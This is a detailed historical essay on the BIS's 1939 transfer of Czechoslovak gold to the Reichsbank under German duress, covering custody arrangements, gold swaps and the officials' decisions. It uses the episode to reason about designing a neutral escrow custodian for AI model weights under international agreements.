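# The Bank for International Settlements and the 1939 transfer of Czechoslovak gold: a test case for a trustee of AI weights

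## What was the BIS, and why does its conduct in 1939 bear on who should hold AI weights?

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is a bank for central banks in Basel, Switzerland. In March 1939, days after German troops occupied Prague, the National Bank of Czechoslovakia ordered it to move about 23 tonnes of gold to an account of the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank. The BIS carried out the order, which was genuine and correctly signed, but which the Czechoslovak bank had given under duress. The BIS writes in the history on its website that the duress came to light only later.

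The episode bears on a problem in agreements between states about AI. Suppose a country agrees not to train powerful AI models, and in return another country promises it lasting use of the best ones. The first country would need years to rebuild the ability it gave up, while the second could break its promise in an afternoon by closing an account. So the first country will want proof that nobody can cut it off later, when it has little left to bargain with.

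One possible answer is to deposit the model weights with a neutral body. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. In weight escrow, a depositor, usually the developer or its home state, gives the weights to a third party, which releases them, or access to them, on agreed conditions. The beneficiary is the state promised access. A custodian is anyone who holds an asset for someone else. The value of the arrangement depends on how the custodian behaves when a stronger state puts pressure on it. The BIS of 1939 looks much like the custodian one would design for this role. Governments had founded it by treaty, it was based in a neutral country, and the treaties barred governments from seizing its assets.

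### From reparations to central banking

The BIS was created as a result of the Hague Conference of January 1930, where governments adopted the Young Plan, which was meant to settle Germany's First World War reparations permanently. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom signed a convention with Switzerland (reprinted in the BIS's *Basic Texts*, 2019). Switzerland agreed to give the new bank a charter with the force of law and not to change it without the other signatories' consent. The founding shareholders were the central banks of those six countries and a group of American commercial banks, since the US Federal Reserve did not take up its place until 1994. The bank opened on 17 May 1930, and nineteen more European central banks subscribed to its capital within two years.

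The BIS had three purposes, according to its *Introductory note on the Bank for International Settlements, 1930-1945* (1997): to act as trustee or agent in international settlements, above all German reparations; to promote cooperation among central banks; and to provide extra facilities for international finance. The first purpose gave the bank its name. It took over the work of the Agent General for Reparations, who had collected Germany's yearly payments and passed them on to the creditor governments. It also served the investors who had bought Germany's international bonds. It was the trustee for the Young Loan of 1930, but only the fiscal agent, a sort of paymaster, to the trustees of the Dawes Loan of 1924.

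Most of this work soon disappeared. After the banking crisis of 1931, a one-year moratorium interrupted reparations, and the Lausanne Agreement of July 1932 effectively ended them. From 1 July 1934, Germany also stopped supplying foreign currency for the Dawes and Young loans. The BIS remained trustee but had very little to distribute. It still held large investments in Germany, which it had made in the early 1930s under the Young Plan. By September 1939 these stood at 294 million Swiss gold francs, equivalent to about 85 tonnes of gold and more than half of the bank's assets.

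The bank's remaining work was central banking. The governors met in Basel every month. Between meetings the bank took deposits of gold and currency from central banks, traded both for them, and lent against harvests and exports. It could not lend to governments, open current accounts in their name, or take deposits from individuals. In 1938 it began to settle debts between national post offices by moving small weights of gold between accounts on its books.

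### Who ran it

The directors, not the shareholders, controlled the BIS, according to a history of the war years held in the Bank of England's archive. The governors of the founding central banks sat on the Board by right, and Montagu Norman, the governor of the Bank of England, also nominated a second British director. The Board elected as additional members the central bank governors of a few other countries, including Sweden, Switzerland and the Netherlands.

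The BIS's annual report of May 1939 listed seventeen directors, three of them German and none from Prague. One of the Germans, Walther Funk, had become President of the Reichsbank in January and was also Hitler's Minister for Economic Affairs.

The National Bank of Czechoslovakia had 4,000 of the 200,000 votes at the yearly General Meeting, but according to a note under the table of votes, the voting rights of the shares issued in Czechoslovakia had "not yet been determined". The Reichsbank had 23,772 votes, while the central banks of Belgium, Britain, France and Italy had 19,772 each. The difference of 4,000 equals the holding of an ordinary member, and the table omits the central bank of Austria, which Germany had annexed the year before. The extra votes were probably Austria's. If so, a state that annexed a fellow member also gained its votes in the General Meeting. This mattered little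 in practice because the General Meeting did not run the bank, but a designer of a custodian for AI weights would want to take it into account.

The Chairman led the Board, and the President ran the bank from day to day with a General Manager under him. Sir Otto Niemeyer, the Bank of England's second director, was Chairman from 1937 to 1940, and a Dutchman, J. W. Beyen, was President in March 1939. (One person held both posts from 1948 until the bank abolished the presidency; BIS 2005.) Norman regarded the President as neutral and thought directors should not press him for political reasons. The President therefore handled any customer's order that arrived between Board meetings, and the directors, who included the governors of the Bank of England and the Bank of France, might learn of it only after it was done.

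### Gold without a vault

The BIS held gold for many central banks but had no storage in Basel, and still has none. It kept the gold in the vaults of other central banks, in London, Amsterdam, Brussels, Berne, New York and elsewhere, under its own name and often in numbered accounts.

The Czechoslovak gold in London was in layered custody. The National Bank of Czechoslovakia owned it, the BIS held it for the National Bank, and the Bank of England held it for the BIS in an account called No. 2. The National Bank gave orders only to the BIS, which gave its own orders to the Bank of England. The Bank of England had no contract with the National Bank about this gold and ordinarily had no reason to ask the National Bank anything.

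Officially, London knew nothing about who owned the gold. At the end of May 1939 Norman wrote to the Chancellor of the Exchequer that the Bank of England held gold for the BIS from time to time and could not tell whether it belonged to the BIS or to the BIS's customers. A week or so later a Treasury minister, Captain Crookshank, told the House of Commons that he had no power to find out how much gold the Bank held for the BIS (Hansard 1939). The Bank later acknowledged in its own history that its staff had been "fairly sure" that account No. 2 was the Czechoslovak one, and had believed, with less certainty, that another account, No. 17, was the Reichsbank's. So the people who handled the gold had a good idea who owned it, and the layers mattered more because they made ownership none of those people's business.

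The layers existed because they saved a lot of trouble. In a location swap, a central bank that had gold in Amsterdam and wanted it in New York could give the BIS its bars in Amsterdam and receive others in New York, without shipping anything. Demand for both swaps and shipments rose steeply as war approached. From June 1938 to August 1939 the BIS shipped 231 tonnes and swapped another 74, according to its *Note on gold shipments and gold exchanges* (1997). The Reichsbank was by far the largest customer among the central banks, with 76 tonnes of the shipments and half of the swaps. The central bank in Prague accounted for 5 tonnes of shipments and 1.5 tonnes of swaps. An instruction to move gold, even a large amount and even for the Reichsbank, was routine for the BIS.

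The BIS held customers' gold on two kinds of account. To see the difference, suppose a central bank delivers 80 bars of 12.5 kilograms each, one tonne in all, to the Bank of England for the BIS to hold.

If the gold is *earmarked*, the BIS sets those 80 bars aside for the customer and must produce the same bars in London when the customer asks for them. If the customer wants to pay 200 kilograms to Norway, 16 particular bars must change owner.

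If the gold goes into a *gold sight account*, the BIS credits the customer with 1,000 kilograms and may use the bars for other business. To pay Norway, the BIS deducts 200 kilograms from one account and credits them to another, without moving any bars. When the customer asks for the remaining 800 kilograms, the BIS must provide bars in London up to that weight, but it can use any bars of the same type. If the BIS ran short of gold, an owner of earmarked bars could still identify its own bars, while a sight account holder would have a claim to a weight of gold, as would every other sight customer.

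Earmarking was the main business by volume. On 31 March 1938 the bank held earmarked gold worth 479.1 million Swiss gold francs, about 139 tonnes. A year later, after heavy withdrawals and sales, it held about half that. All the sight accounts together never exceeded 9.8 million francs in that year, or less than 3 tonnes. The 23 tonnes of Czechoslovak gold could not have been held in sight accounts, so Prague had almost certainly chosen earmarking, the safer form.

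Earmarking protects an owner only from a custodian that loses the gold, lends it out or goes bankrupt. The BIS owed delivery on demand whether or not the gold was earmarked. Under its statutes, at least in today's wording, earmarked gold is "transferable on their order", meaning the order of the central banks that own it. Earmarking therefore does not protect an owner whom someone else can force to give that order.

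### Banker and trustee

That weakness comes from the legal role in which the BIS held the gold. A *depositary* must return or move an asset when its customer says so, whereas a *trustee* must act in the interest of named beneficiaries under the terms of a trust, which can oblige it to resist the party that set the trust up. The BIS did both kinds of work, and its present statutes list custody of gold for central banks and agreements to act as trustee in separate clauses.

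The Dawes Loan shows how trustees behaved under pressure in the 1930s. German tax offices had to pay certain revenues directly into the trustees' account at the Reichsbank. Each month, once enough had come in to cover the next instalment to bondholders, a standing order let the Reichsbank release the rest to the German government. In July 1934 Germany failed to pay the instalment, and the trustees revoked the standing order so that nothing more could leave the account. The government then stopped the revenues from reaching the account, the BIS reported the following year. The trustees asked the Reichsbank to exchange the 4.3 million reichsmarks they had left for foreign currency, and the Reichsbank refused.

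On the Young Loan, where it was trustee in its own right, the BIS protested at once and formally reserved the bondholders' rights. It also told the governments concerned that their side deals with Germany, which paid some bondholders and not others, broke the terms of the loan. The BIS was itself answerable to the bondholders, and one sued it in Basel over how it had divided the money that did arrive. The court found for the bank in April 1935.

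The closest comparison with Prague is Austria. The BIS was also trustee for an international loan the Austrian government raised in 1930. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, the revenues that secured the loan stopped passing through the trustee's account, and the German government declared that it did not recognise any legal succession to Austria's loan debts. In its annual report, published on 8 May 1939, less than two months after it had moved the Czechoslovak gold, the BIS wrote that it had "emphatically protested".

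It would be easy to read this as hypocrisy. I think the simpler reading, that the bank had two different jobs, fits better.

The BIS had a contract to enforce on behalf of bondholders for the Austrian loan, but it held the Czechoslovak gold as a banker. It had to carry out its customer's orders, and there was no separate beneficiary.

Neither role gave full protection. As a trustee, the BIS had a duty to resist Germany but lacked the means, because the money it was meant to guard came from German and Austrian taxes and never left Germany's reach. As a banker, it could have resisted because the gold was in London under its own name, but no trust required it to.

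Escrow of AI weights would add a difficulty that Czechoslovakia did not face. Its National Bank was both depositor and beneficiary of the gold, whereas the depositor of AI weights would be the developer or its home state, and the beneficiary would be a different state. A mere depositary would have to return the weights whenever the depositor asked, which is what the beneficiary fears. A state that relies on escrow therefore needs a custodian with a trustee's duties, and needs the weights and the computers to run them kept where the depositor cannot reach them.

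## How did the gold pass from Prague's account to the Reichsbank's?

Czechoslovakia had almost no gold in 1919, a year after independence, and built up its reserves partly through public collections. It had about 40 tonnes by 1926 and 94 tonnes in September 1938, according to the historian Brown's *The Gold Chase* (2000). As the threat from Nazi Germany grew during the 1930s, the government moved gold abroad, much of it to the BIS and other Western banks. Brown attributes the choice of the BIS to President Edvard Beneš's misguided faith in international institutions.

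Gold kept at home was no safer. In June 1940 the Reichsbank took 6.4 tonnes of gold coins from the National Bank in Prague to Berlin, two days after the German governor of the occupied country wrote that they had to be sent there. *The Tripartite Commission and the Czechoslovak Monetary Gold* (Michálek, 2017) takes that figure from the letters Czechoslovakia wrote in 1947 and 1948 to reclaim its gold. The letters give a claimant's version of events, but the government had to support them with extracts from the National Bank's books, and several of the figures agree with records from Basel and London.

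Prague also used the BIS to move gold between foreign vaults, at least once in an exchange with the Reichsbank. On 25 July 1938 Prague gave the BIS 120 bars in Bern and received 120 bars in Brussels. The BIS's lists of gold exchanges show that the Reichsbank supplied the Brussels bars and received the Bern bars the same day. Each central bank dealt only with the BIS and may not have known who the other was. The BIS used the same method on a much larger scale in March 1939.

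### The gold for the Sudetenland

At Munich at the end of September 1938, Britain, France and Italy agreed that Germany could annex the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Germany withdrew the Czechoslovak banknotes circulating there and demanded the gold that had backed them. Two officials of the National Bank negotiated the transfer in Berlin, and the bank telegraphed instructions to its custodians.

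The Czechoslovak lists that Michálek cites give three batches of bars:

- 125 bars, or 1,486 kg, which the BIS held in Bern
- 47 bars, or 580 kg, which the BIS held in Brussels
- 921 bars, or 11,218 kg, at the Swiss National Bank

Together they come to 13.3 tonnes. Brown writes that Germany required 14.5 tonnes, and neither historian explains the difference.

Neither gives a date for the transfer, but the BIS's list of shipments narrows it down. On 23 March 1939 the BIS sent 125 bars, weighing 1,468.35684 kg by its records, from Bern to New York on the liner *Manhattan* for its own account. The Czechoslovak figure for the 125 bars in Bern is 1,486.35684 kg. The weights differ only in the order of the 6 and the 8 before the decimal point, so these were almost certainly the same bars, with one weight miscopied. The BIS's total for the month adds up only with its own figure, so the error was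 probably made on the Czechoslovak side or in a later transcription.

The BIS therefore owned this part of the Sudetenland gold by 23 March. It recorded no exchange with the Reichsbank for gold in Bern between the Munich agreement and that day, so it had presumably bought the bars, either from the Reichsbank or from someone who had got them from it. The bars must have left Prague's account in the preceding six months. They more likely left before the occupation, because the Reichsbank would hardly have needed talks in Berlin once it had its own man inside the National Bank. There is no similar clue for the other two batches.

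The Swiss National Bank held most of the Sudetenland gold. Like the BIS, it was a custodian in a neutral country that carried out an order Germany had extracted from Prague. Germany had probably begun extracting such orders while Czechoslovakia still had its own government.

### From account No. 2 to account No. 17

German troops occupied Prague on 15 March 1939. Friedrich Müller, a special commissioner of the Reichsbank, arrived with them. Brown writes that Müller went straight to the National Bank and demanded that its directors sign over the gold the bank held in London through the BIS.

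František Peroutka, the National Bank's general director, and Josef Malík, head of its foreign currency department, signed the order to the BIS, which was dated Saturday 18 March.

On Tuesday 21 March the Chief Cashier of the Bank of England received the BIS's own instruction to move about £5.6 million of gold from BIS account No. 2 to BIS account No. 17. The Bank of England's history says the Bank did so the same day and moved a small further amount on the 22nd. Both accounts were in the BIS's name, so the gold stayed with the same customer on the Bank of England's books. The transfer came six days after the troops arrived, with only one full working day between the date on Prague's letter and the transfer in London.

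The BIS wrote to the National Bank on Friday 24 March to confirm that it had carried out the order.

The account that the Reichsbank later opened for this gold in Berlin records the exact quantity as 1,845 bars containing 23,087.3 kg of pure gold. In March 1939 the US Treasury paid $35 for an ounce of gold and a pound was worth about $4.68, so a kilogram of gold was worth about £240. At that price the bars were worth £5.55 million, within about one per cent of the Bank of England's rounded figure of £5.6 million.

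### How the Reichsbank got gold out of London without shipping it

The Reichsbank now had gold in London, where a British government might later block it. By 31 March, according to the Bank of England's history, about £4 million of the gold in account No. 17 had passed to the central banks of Belgium and the Netherlands, and the rest had been sold in London.

The BIS's lists show how the larger part of this worked. On 23 and 24 March the BIS made four location swaps with the Reichsbank, taking gold in London and giving gold in Amsterdam and Brussels:

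| Date | Reichsbank gave in London | Reichsbank received | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March | 287 bars, 3,593 kg | 308 bars, 3,600 kg | Amsterdam |
| 23 March | 286 bars, 3,593 kg | 289 bars, 3,592 kg | Brussels |
| 24 March | 400 bars, 5,000 kg | 403 bars, 5,001 kg | Amsterdam |
| 24 March | 399 bars, 4,994 kg | 400 bars, 5,011 kg | Brussels |
| Total | 1,372 bars, 17,180 kg | 1,400 bars, 17,204 kg | |

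To get the gold in Amsterdam and Brussels, the BIS made four more swaps on the same two days. The Dutch central bank supplied all 711 bars in Amsterdam and took the matching bars in London. The Belgian central bank supplied 649 of the 689 bars in Brussels on the same terms. The BIS seems to have provided the last 40 from its own stock and kept 40 bars in London in return.

The two central banks therefore received 16.7 tonnes in London, worth £4.0 million at £240 a kilogram. That is the amount given in the Bank of England's history. The BIS recorded the gold as the Reichsbank's and never called it Czechoslovak, but the dates, places and value match so closely that it almost certainly was. On these figures, the Reichsbank had about 5.9 tonnes left to sell in London, worth roughly £1.4 million.

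The exchange suited everyone involved. With war approaching, the Dutch and Belgian central banks got gold on the far side of the English Channel, and the Reichsbank got gold that it could take to Berlin overland. On 1 April the BIS sent 711 bars from Amsterdam to Berlin for the Reichsbank, and their weight matches the two Amsterdam lots in the table to within a hundredth of a gram. Another 432 bars followed from Brussels between 1 and 3 April. Within three weeks of the occupation, 14 tonnes of gold had reached Berlin. Most of the bars that had belonged to Prague were probably still in London, now owned by the Dutch and Belgian central banks.

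The eight transactions of 23 and 24 March were the BIS's only gold swaps that month. They made up nearly half, by weight, of all its gold swaps between June 1938 and the outbreak of war. In every other month of that period, it swapped less than 7 tonnes.

They also left very little for an outsider to see. The British press took up the story only in the second half of May, and *Diary, Book 199* (1939), a volume of US Treasury papers, preserves cuttings from the following days. The *Daily Herald* reported on 27 May that everyone in the City who ought to know believed the gold was still in the Bank of England's vaults. Three days later the *Financial News* dated the transfer to early May. The *Daily Mail* noted on 31 May that bullion export figures showed no shipment to Germany or Switzerland. The papers also disagreed on the value, putting it at £5 million or £6 million.

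The export figures were no help because the gold that went to Berlin had never been in Britain. The *Daily Herald* may well have been right about where most of the London bars were, but the bars had changed owner two months earlier.

This affects which safeguards could have worked. Once the gold was in account No. 17, anyone who wanted to stop it in London had about two days. After the swaps, only the authorities in Amsterdam and Brussels could have held up most of it, and they had about a week. The BIS sent Prague its confirmation on the day of the last swaps. If a custodian of AI weights notified a beneficiary only after carrying out an order, the beneficiary would have no better chance to object than Prague did.

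### The account in Berlin

On paper, the transfer only changed the custodian of Prague's gold from the BIS to the Reichsbank. Michálek reports that on 15 May 1939 the Reichsbank opened an account called *Sonderlagerung*, or "special storage", and credited it with the 1,845 bars. On 12 June it wrote to the National Bank to confirm that it had received the gold, which the National Bank continued to record in its books as its own property.

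The Reichsbank then bought a large part of the gold. Between 1 April 1939 and 16 May 1940 the National Bank had to sell it 1,034 bars, or 12,769 kg. That left 10,318 kg in the account. (The period begins six weeks before the account existed, so either the first sales came before the account or the dates are only those of the accounting period.)

The Reichsbank paid 35.5 million reichsmarks for the gold, or about 2,783 reichsmarks a kilogram. This was close to the official price, so Germany did not cheat on the price. Prague lost because it had no say in how the money was used. During the same period it had to find foreign currency worth 36.7 million reichsmarks to pay for imports, most of them for German companies and German residents. The proceeds of the gold went on these imports but fell 1.1 million reichsmarks short, so the National Bank had to give the Reichsbank $461,277 that it held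 at the Chase National Bank in New York.

On 15 May, 1,845 bars were entered in Prague's name in Berlin, although the Reichsbank had swapped or sold those bars in London in March. The BIS's lists partly explain this. The Reichsbank had received other gold in return for most of the bars, and some of that gold was in Berlin. But only 1,143 bars had arrived there through the BIS since the occupation, and the Reichsbank had sold several hundred of the London bars outright. The entry therefore cannot be a list of the bars that came back through the swaps.

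The Reichsbank most likely copied the number and weight of the bars from the London transfer and treated the account as a debt of that much gold. It could also have set aside 1,845 bars from its own reserves, although it would be odd if they had happened to weigh the right amount. The surviving evidence does not settle the question, and the National Bank told the Commission in 1948 that it had not known what was really happening to the gold.

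If the Berlin account was only a debt, the transfer changed what Prague owned as well as where the gold was held. In London the gold had almost certainly been earmarked, meaning that specific bars were set aside for their owner. In Berlin Prague would have had something close to a gold sight account, which is a claim to a quantity of gold rather than to particular bars. That claim would have been against the Reichsbank, which had taken the gold, even though the account's name included the word "storage".

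The National Bank later chose to add to its gold in Berlin. By 1941 the occupation authorities were using up its foreign currency on imports, and it tried to make some of the money harder for them to reach by converting it into gold. It gave the Reichsbank 20 million Swiss francs, 10 million Swedish crowns, 2.4 million Dutch guilders and 6 million reichsmarks, and received a credit of about 9.6 tonnes of gold in a separate account. In August 1942 it needed Swiss francs for more imports and had to sell 719 kg back. The rest stayed in the account, and the National Bank did not know what had become of that gold either.

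### Other gold that passed through London in 1939

The March transfer is easy to confuse with a transaction on 1 June 1939, at the height of the scandal in Britain. That day the BIS had the Bank of England sell £440,000 of gold from a different account, No. 19, and ship £420,000 more to New York. The Reichsbank had sent this gold to London, and it had not come from Prague's account.

This time the Bank of England consulted the Chancellor of the Exchequer before acting, and he wanted an opinion from the government's legal advisers, the Law Officers. The BIS then asked what was causing the delay and warned that it had payments to make the next day. The Bank of England went ahead without the opinion, and the Law Officers later upheld its decision.

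The BIS's lists include what looks like the same shipment, 141 bars (1,760 kg) that left London for New York on the *Champlain* on 3 June. At £240 a kilogram they were worth about £422,000. The lists also show that the Reichsbank had sent 201 bars to London from Bern on 28 April and 144 from Brussels on 4 May. Its gold in London could have come from these deliveries, which together were more than enough for both the sale and the shipment.

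The bars from Brussels complicate the distinction a little. The Reichsbank received 689 bars there in the March swaps and sent only 432 on to Berlin in early April. Some of the 144 bars it sent to London in May may have been among the remainder. If so, part of the gold in the June transaction had been obtained by Germany in exchange for Czechoslovakia's. The BIS did not list individual bars, so this is only a possibility.

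A later shipment suggests that the order of 18 March may not have covered all the gold Prague held with the BIS in London. On 24 August 1939, eight days before Germany invaded Poland, the BIS shipped 211 bars from London to Bern and 210 from London to Amsterdam, 5.2 tonnes in all, for the account of the central bank in Prague. The BIS had recorded no shipment or swap that brought gold to London for Prague in the preceding fifteen months. The bars may have been there all along, or Prague may have acquired them in London after March through a purchase or a transfer between accounts, neither of which the lists cover.

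## Why did the BIS obey the order?

Johan Beyen, the BIS's Dutch President, made the decision without calling a Board meeting. Prague's order was dated Saturday 18 March 1939. Unless he was willing to make Germany wait, Beyen had only that weekend and Monday to check the order and ask for advice before the BIS sent its instruction to London.

### What Beyen said he did

Beyen gave his fullest account in a memoir, *Money in a Maelstrom* (1949). Wrenn (2022) summarises it in *The Bank for International Settlements and the Rise of Financial and Political Instability*, a very critical history of the bank. Beyen argued that the BIS's statutes left him no choice. He still hoped that somebody would stop him, so he made urgent inquiries, but nobody answered and he approved the transfer. He did not name the people he approached. Wrenn takes them to be Pierre Fournier, the governor of the Bank of France,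 and presumably Montagu Norman, both of whom sat on the BIS Board.

He had sounded much calmer at the time. On 31 May 1939, during an uproar in the British press, he told an interviewer in Basel that the transfer was a purely technical matter and that nobody had applied any pressure, according to *Purely Technical*, a news agency report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive.

Beyen gave a third version in a December 1941 letter to Cameron Cobbold of the Bank of England. Wrenn quotes the letter from Gianni Toniolo's 2005 history of the BIS. Beyen recalled that Sir Otto Niemeyer, the Chairman, had been astonished to find Fournier protesting about the transfer. According to Beyen, only Fournier could have had the Board deal with the matter, and he had sent word to Beyen that he "desired to take no action".

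These versions do not fit together well. If the transfer was a purely technical matter, Beyen had no reason to look for directors to stop him, and if a director sent word that he would do nothing, Beyen did get an answer. Perhaps Fournier declined and the others never replied. Beyen was defending himself each time, and in both the letter and the memoir he shifts some of the blame to others. But in both he also admits, against his own interest, that he had doubts about the transfer before he made it. His complaint about the directors' silence is weak, since anyone he asked had until Tuesday at the latest to reply.

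The role of Roger Auboin, the General Manager, is less clear. He had sat on the General Board of the Bank of France before coming to Basel, so he would have been a natural person to contact Fournier. Wrenn lists him among the four men "at or near the helm" but attributes no action to him. Wrenn also wonders whether the BIS had any lawyers whom Beyen could have asked, so the memoir presumably mentions none.

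The Board met monthly, and the governors had been in Basel just before the occupation. *The First Cause of Stability of Our Currency is the Concentration Camp* (Roufos, 2024) notes that a telegram of 14 March to the US Treasury reported what Walther Funk, the new Reichsbank President, had told them there. The next regular meeting was probably three or four weeks away. Beyen could have involved the Board by calling a special meeting, consulting the directors by telephone or holding the order until April, but he did none of these. A British MP complained in May that the Board, with its two Bank of England members, had "taken a decision" on the gold, but the Board had made no such decision.

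### Authentic, authorised and involuntary

A custodian can ask whether an order is authentic, whether its signers had the authority to sign it, and whether they did so voluntarily.

The order from Prague was authentic. It came from the customer that owned the gold, and the Czechoslovak government later submitted a copy as a genuine document to the Allied commission that distributed recovered gold.

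The signatories, František Peroutka and Josef Malík, also had authority on paper as senior officers of the National Bank. The historian Arthur Smith, whom Wrenn quotes, writes that the Germans wanted to preserve "the appearance of legality" and so did not merge the National Bank into the Reichsbank as they had Austria's central bank. They kept it as a separate institution with much of its staff, so the BIS's customer still existed and its officers could still sign.

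Officers who work under an occupier's special commissioner may have no real authority left, but a bank clerk cannot discover that by checking signatures against an approved list. To find out, the BIS would have had to ask whether the officers were free to refuse.

The order failed on this point because Malík and Peroutka were not acting freely. The evidence is Malík's own account. After escaping to Paris, he wrote to the President of the BIS, still Beyen, on 13 October 1939 that he and Peroutka had acted under pressure. Beyen replied on 29 October, but Michálek describes the reply only as confirming that the letter had arrived, so it is not clear whether Beyen accepted this account.

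The two letters later became important evidence. In November 1947 the Allied commission asked the Czechoslovak government for testimony from the officials who had received the explicit order to transfer the gold. The government submitted the letters in January 1948 as its proof of pressure. A month later it offered them as evidence about the Sudetenland gold too, because Malík and the colleague who had negotiated that transfer with him in Berlin were dead.

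Malík's account is easy to believe, even though he had an obvious interest in clearing his name and wrote seven months after the event. A Reichsbank commissioner had arrived with the troops, and it is hard to see why the National Bank would voluntarily have handed its London gold to the central bank of the occupying country.

The timing of the letter shows how difficult duress is to prove when it matters. The best witnesses were the two men who had signed, and they could not safely speak while they were in Prague. If Beyen had written back on 20 March to ask whether they meant it, they would have had to say yes, quite possibly with the commissioner in the room. Similarly, a cryptographic signature on an order to release or withdraw AI weights could show which key had signed it, but a government that controlled the keyholders could obtain a valid signature.

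### What could the BIS have known in March?

According to the history on the BIS's website, the duress came to light after the transfer. This is true in a narrow sense, since Beyen had no statement from Malík in March and probably did not know what had happened inside the National Bank.

He also knew, as everyone did, that German troops were in Prague, and he knew that the order, dated three days after they arrived, named the occupier's central bank as the recipient. Routine orders, even large ones, usually had some banking purpose, such as moving gold somewhere safer or paying for something. This one instead transferred Prague's gold from a neutral bank to the Reichsbank.

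The BIS also had recent precedents. In 1938, after Germany annexed Austria, the Bank of England handed over the gold it held in the name of Austrian banks, as Time's *Foreign News* recalled the next year. The BIS had held part of the gold that Germany extracted from Prague after the Munich agreement. In the same month as the transfer, the British government rushed a bill through Parliament to stop British banks from handing Czechoslovak assets to the occupiers. The bill was meant mainly to protect British creditors, but it was based on the assumption that orders from Prague might now really come from Berlin.

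At the Basel meeting just before the occupation, Funk also told his colleagues that he intended to continue his predecessor's policies but might change the Reichsbank's legal form to make it more definitely part of the totalitarian state, according to the telegram that Roufos quotes. After that, those who had been there could not easily think of a transfer to the Reichsbank as purely a matter between two central banks.

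By 22 March Fournier had inferred that Prague's central bank might no longer be acting independently, which is the best evidence that the inference was possible. He was worried about assets going to the Germans or to a "German-controlled" Czech bank. He had no letter from Malík either, and drew his conclusion from public facts and perhaps from Beyen's inquiry.

None of this was proof, and a court might not have let the BIS refuse the order permanently based on newspaper reports and a suspicious date. But Beyen needed much less evidence to justify a delay than a refusal, and he surely had enough for a delay.

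### The French proposal

On 22 March Norman told the Committee of Treasury, the Bank of England's inner group of directors, that Fournier had sent him a telephone message with two proposals. The first was that the governors should urge their Treasuries to protest jointly to the President of the BIS against any delivery of Czech assets to the Germans. The second was that the governors themselves should ask the President to transfer no Czech assets until the Board next met in Basel.

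Norman declined both. He thought it would be "wrong and dangerous for the future" of the BIS for a director, especially one acting from a national standpoint, to try to influence the President for political reasons on matters entirely within the President's jurisdiction.

He still held this view in June, after weeks of abuse in Parliament and the press. Shortly before the Board met on 12 June, he wrote to the Chancellor of the Exchequer that MPs' questions had not changed his attitude. He said the British directors would go on treating the "neutral" President and his staff as they had from the beginning, which he believed followed the letter and spirit of the statutes.

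This is a reasonable answer to the first proposal, because a custodian whose officers take instructions from any government is not neutral, and the next instructions might have come from Funk. It is a much weaker answer to the second. Fournier was asking for the gold to stay where it was until the whole Board, including the Germans, could discuss it, not for Norman to tell Beyen what to decide. The Bank of England's history describes the BIS as "entirely controlled" by its directors. If so, a request to wait for them was hardly an attack on the BIS's independence.

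Beyen, by his own account, was waiting for a director to stop him, but Norman believed that a director must not intervene. Each could think the other was responsible, and the order went through.

Wrenn goes further and holds that Norman personally approved the transfer. This is an inference from thin evidence. According to the Bank of England's history, Norman refused the French one day after the transfer. The history does not record that anyone asked for his approval, or that he knew on the 22nd what his staff had done. He may have known, in which case he declined to discuss stopping a transfer that had mostly happened, and there is no sign that he told Fournier this.

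Wrenn also suggests that Fournier protested because he had found out about Norman's approval. This is unlikely, because Fournier's message referred to a "possible" delivery. He seems to have thought that the gold was still in Prague's account. His protest still conflicts with Beyen's letter of 1941, in which Beyen wrote that Fournier had wanted no action. Fournier could have declined to act when Beyen first asked and then changed his mind, perhaps because the French government, which had a treaty of alliance with Czechoslovakia, had objected.

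Beyen could still have frozen everything connected with Prague's order, because the swaps that put most of the gold out of reach began only on the 23rd. But he would have had to block an account that now belonged to the Reichsbank.

### Duty, money or politics

Beyen said the BIS had a duty to obey the order. Article 24 of its statutes made earmarked gold transferable on its owner's order, and Prague had given one. *Diary, Book 199* records that Sir John Simon, the Chancellor, gave the same explanation in the Commons on 25 May, saying that the bank no doubt acted on "what it understands to be its legal obligations".

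Wrenn replies that the same article let the bank take other measures, and that Beyen could have stayed the order or sent the matter to arbitration. Arbitration was unrealistic because the clause Wrenn cites required the disputing parties to agree on an arbitrator, and Prague was in no position to start a dispute. The point about other measures is stronger, but Article 24 left those measures to the Board's judgement, so the point supports calling the Board more than it supports Beyen refusing on his own.

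Wrenn also reports, following the journalist Adam LeBor, that the BIS refused to transfer shares to the Reichsbank during the crisis. Shares, unlike gold, carry membership and votes, so the bank may have had a separate legal reason to refuse. Still, the refusal suggests that it could say no to the Reichsbank when it thought the rules allowed it.

Norman wanted the BIS to survive. Roufos argues that preserving the bank for its work after a war was an excuse made later, because hardly any central banker expected a general war in the spring of 1939. Roufos is right that the talk of post-war problems came later. But Norman spoke on 22 March itself of danger to the bank's future, and he could fear for the bank without expecting a war. If the directors had begun to use the BIS against one another, Germany might have left, and a bank for Europe's central banks would have had little purpose without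 Germany.

The BIS also had its investments in Germany to consider. They totaled 294 million Swiss gold francs in September 1939 and probably about the same in March. The Czechoslovak gold was worth about 80 million francs. According to the BIS, its shareholders had paid in a quarter of the nominal value of 200,000 shares of 2,500 francs each, or 125 million francs. The bank had therefore placed more than twice its paid-up capital in a country that had already defaulted on the Dawes and Young loans. Germany was still paying interest on the BIS's investments, but could have stopped at any time.

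So handing over the gold cost the BIS nothing, because the gold was Prague's, whereas refusing might have cost it more than its capital, unless it could have passed some of the loss on to others. That is a strong motive to obey. But there is no sign that Beyen or anyone else mentioned the investments when the order arrived, and the bank did not always keep quiet to protect them. It had the same money in Germany when it protested over the Young Loan, and again when it protested over Austria's loan. Those protests were less risky than refusing the order, though, because they annoyed the German government without keeping from it anything already in its grasp, while a refusal would have kept back 23 tonnes of gold. The investments could also have influenced the bank without anyone discussing them, by making a quarrel with Berlin seem unthinkable.

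Roufos puts more weight on solidarity among central bankers. Norman had been a close friend of Hjalmar Schacht, Funk's predecessor at the Reichsbank, since the 1920s. In January 1939 he travelled to Berlin, against the advice of the Foreign Office, and became godfather to Schacht's grandchild. But Hitler dismissed Schacht later that month, so by March the friendship could no longer do much for the Reichsbank. Nor does it explain Beyen's conduct. Norman and Schacht's shared doctrine that central bankers should keep politicians out of their business explains more, and Norman's answer to the French seems to apply it. However, it doesn't explain why Fournier, also a central banker, wanted to bring in the Treasuries.

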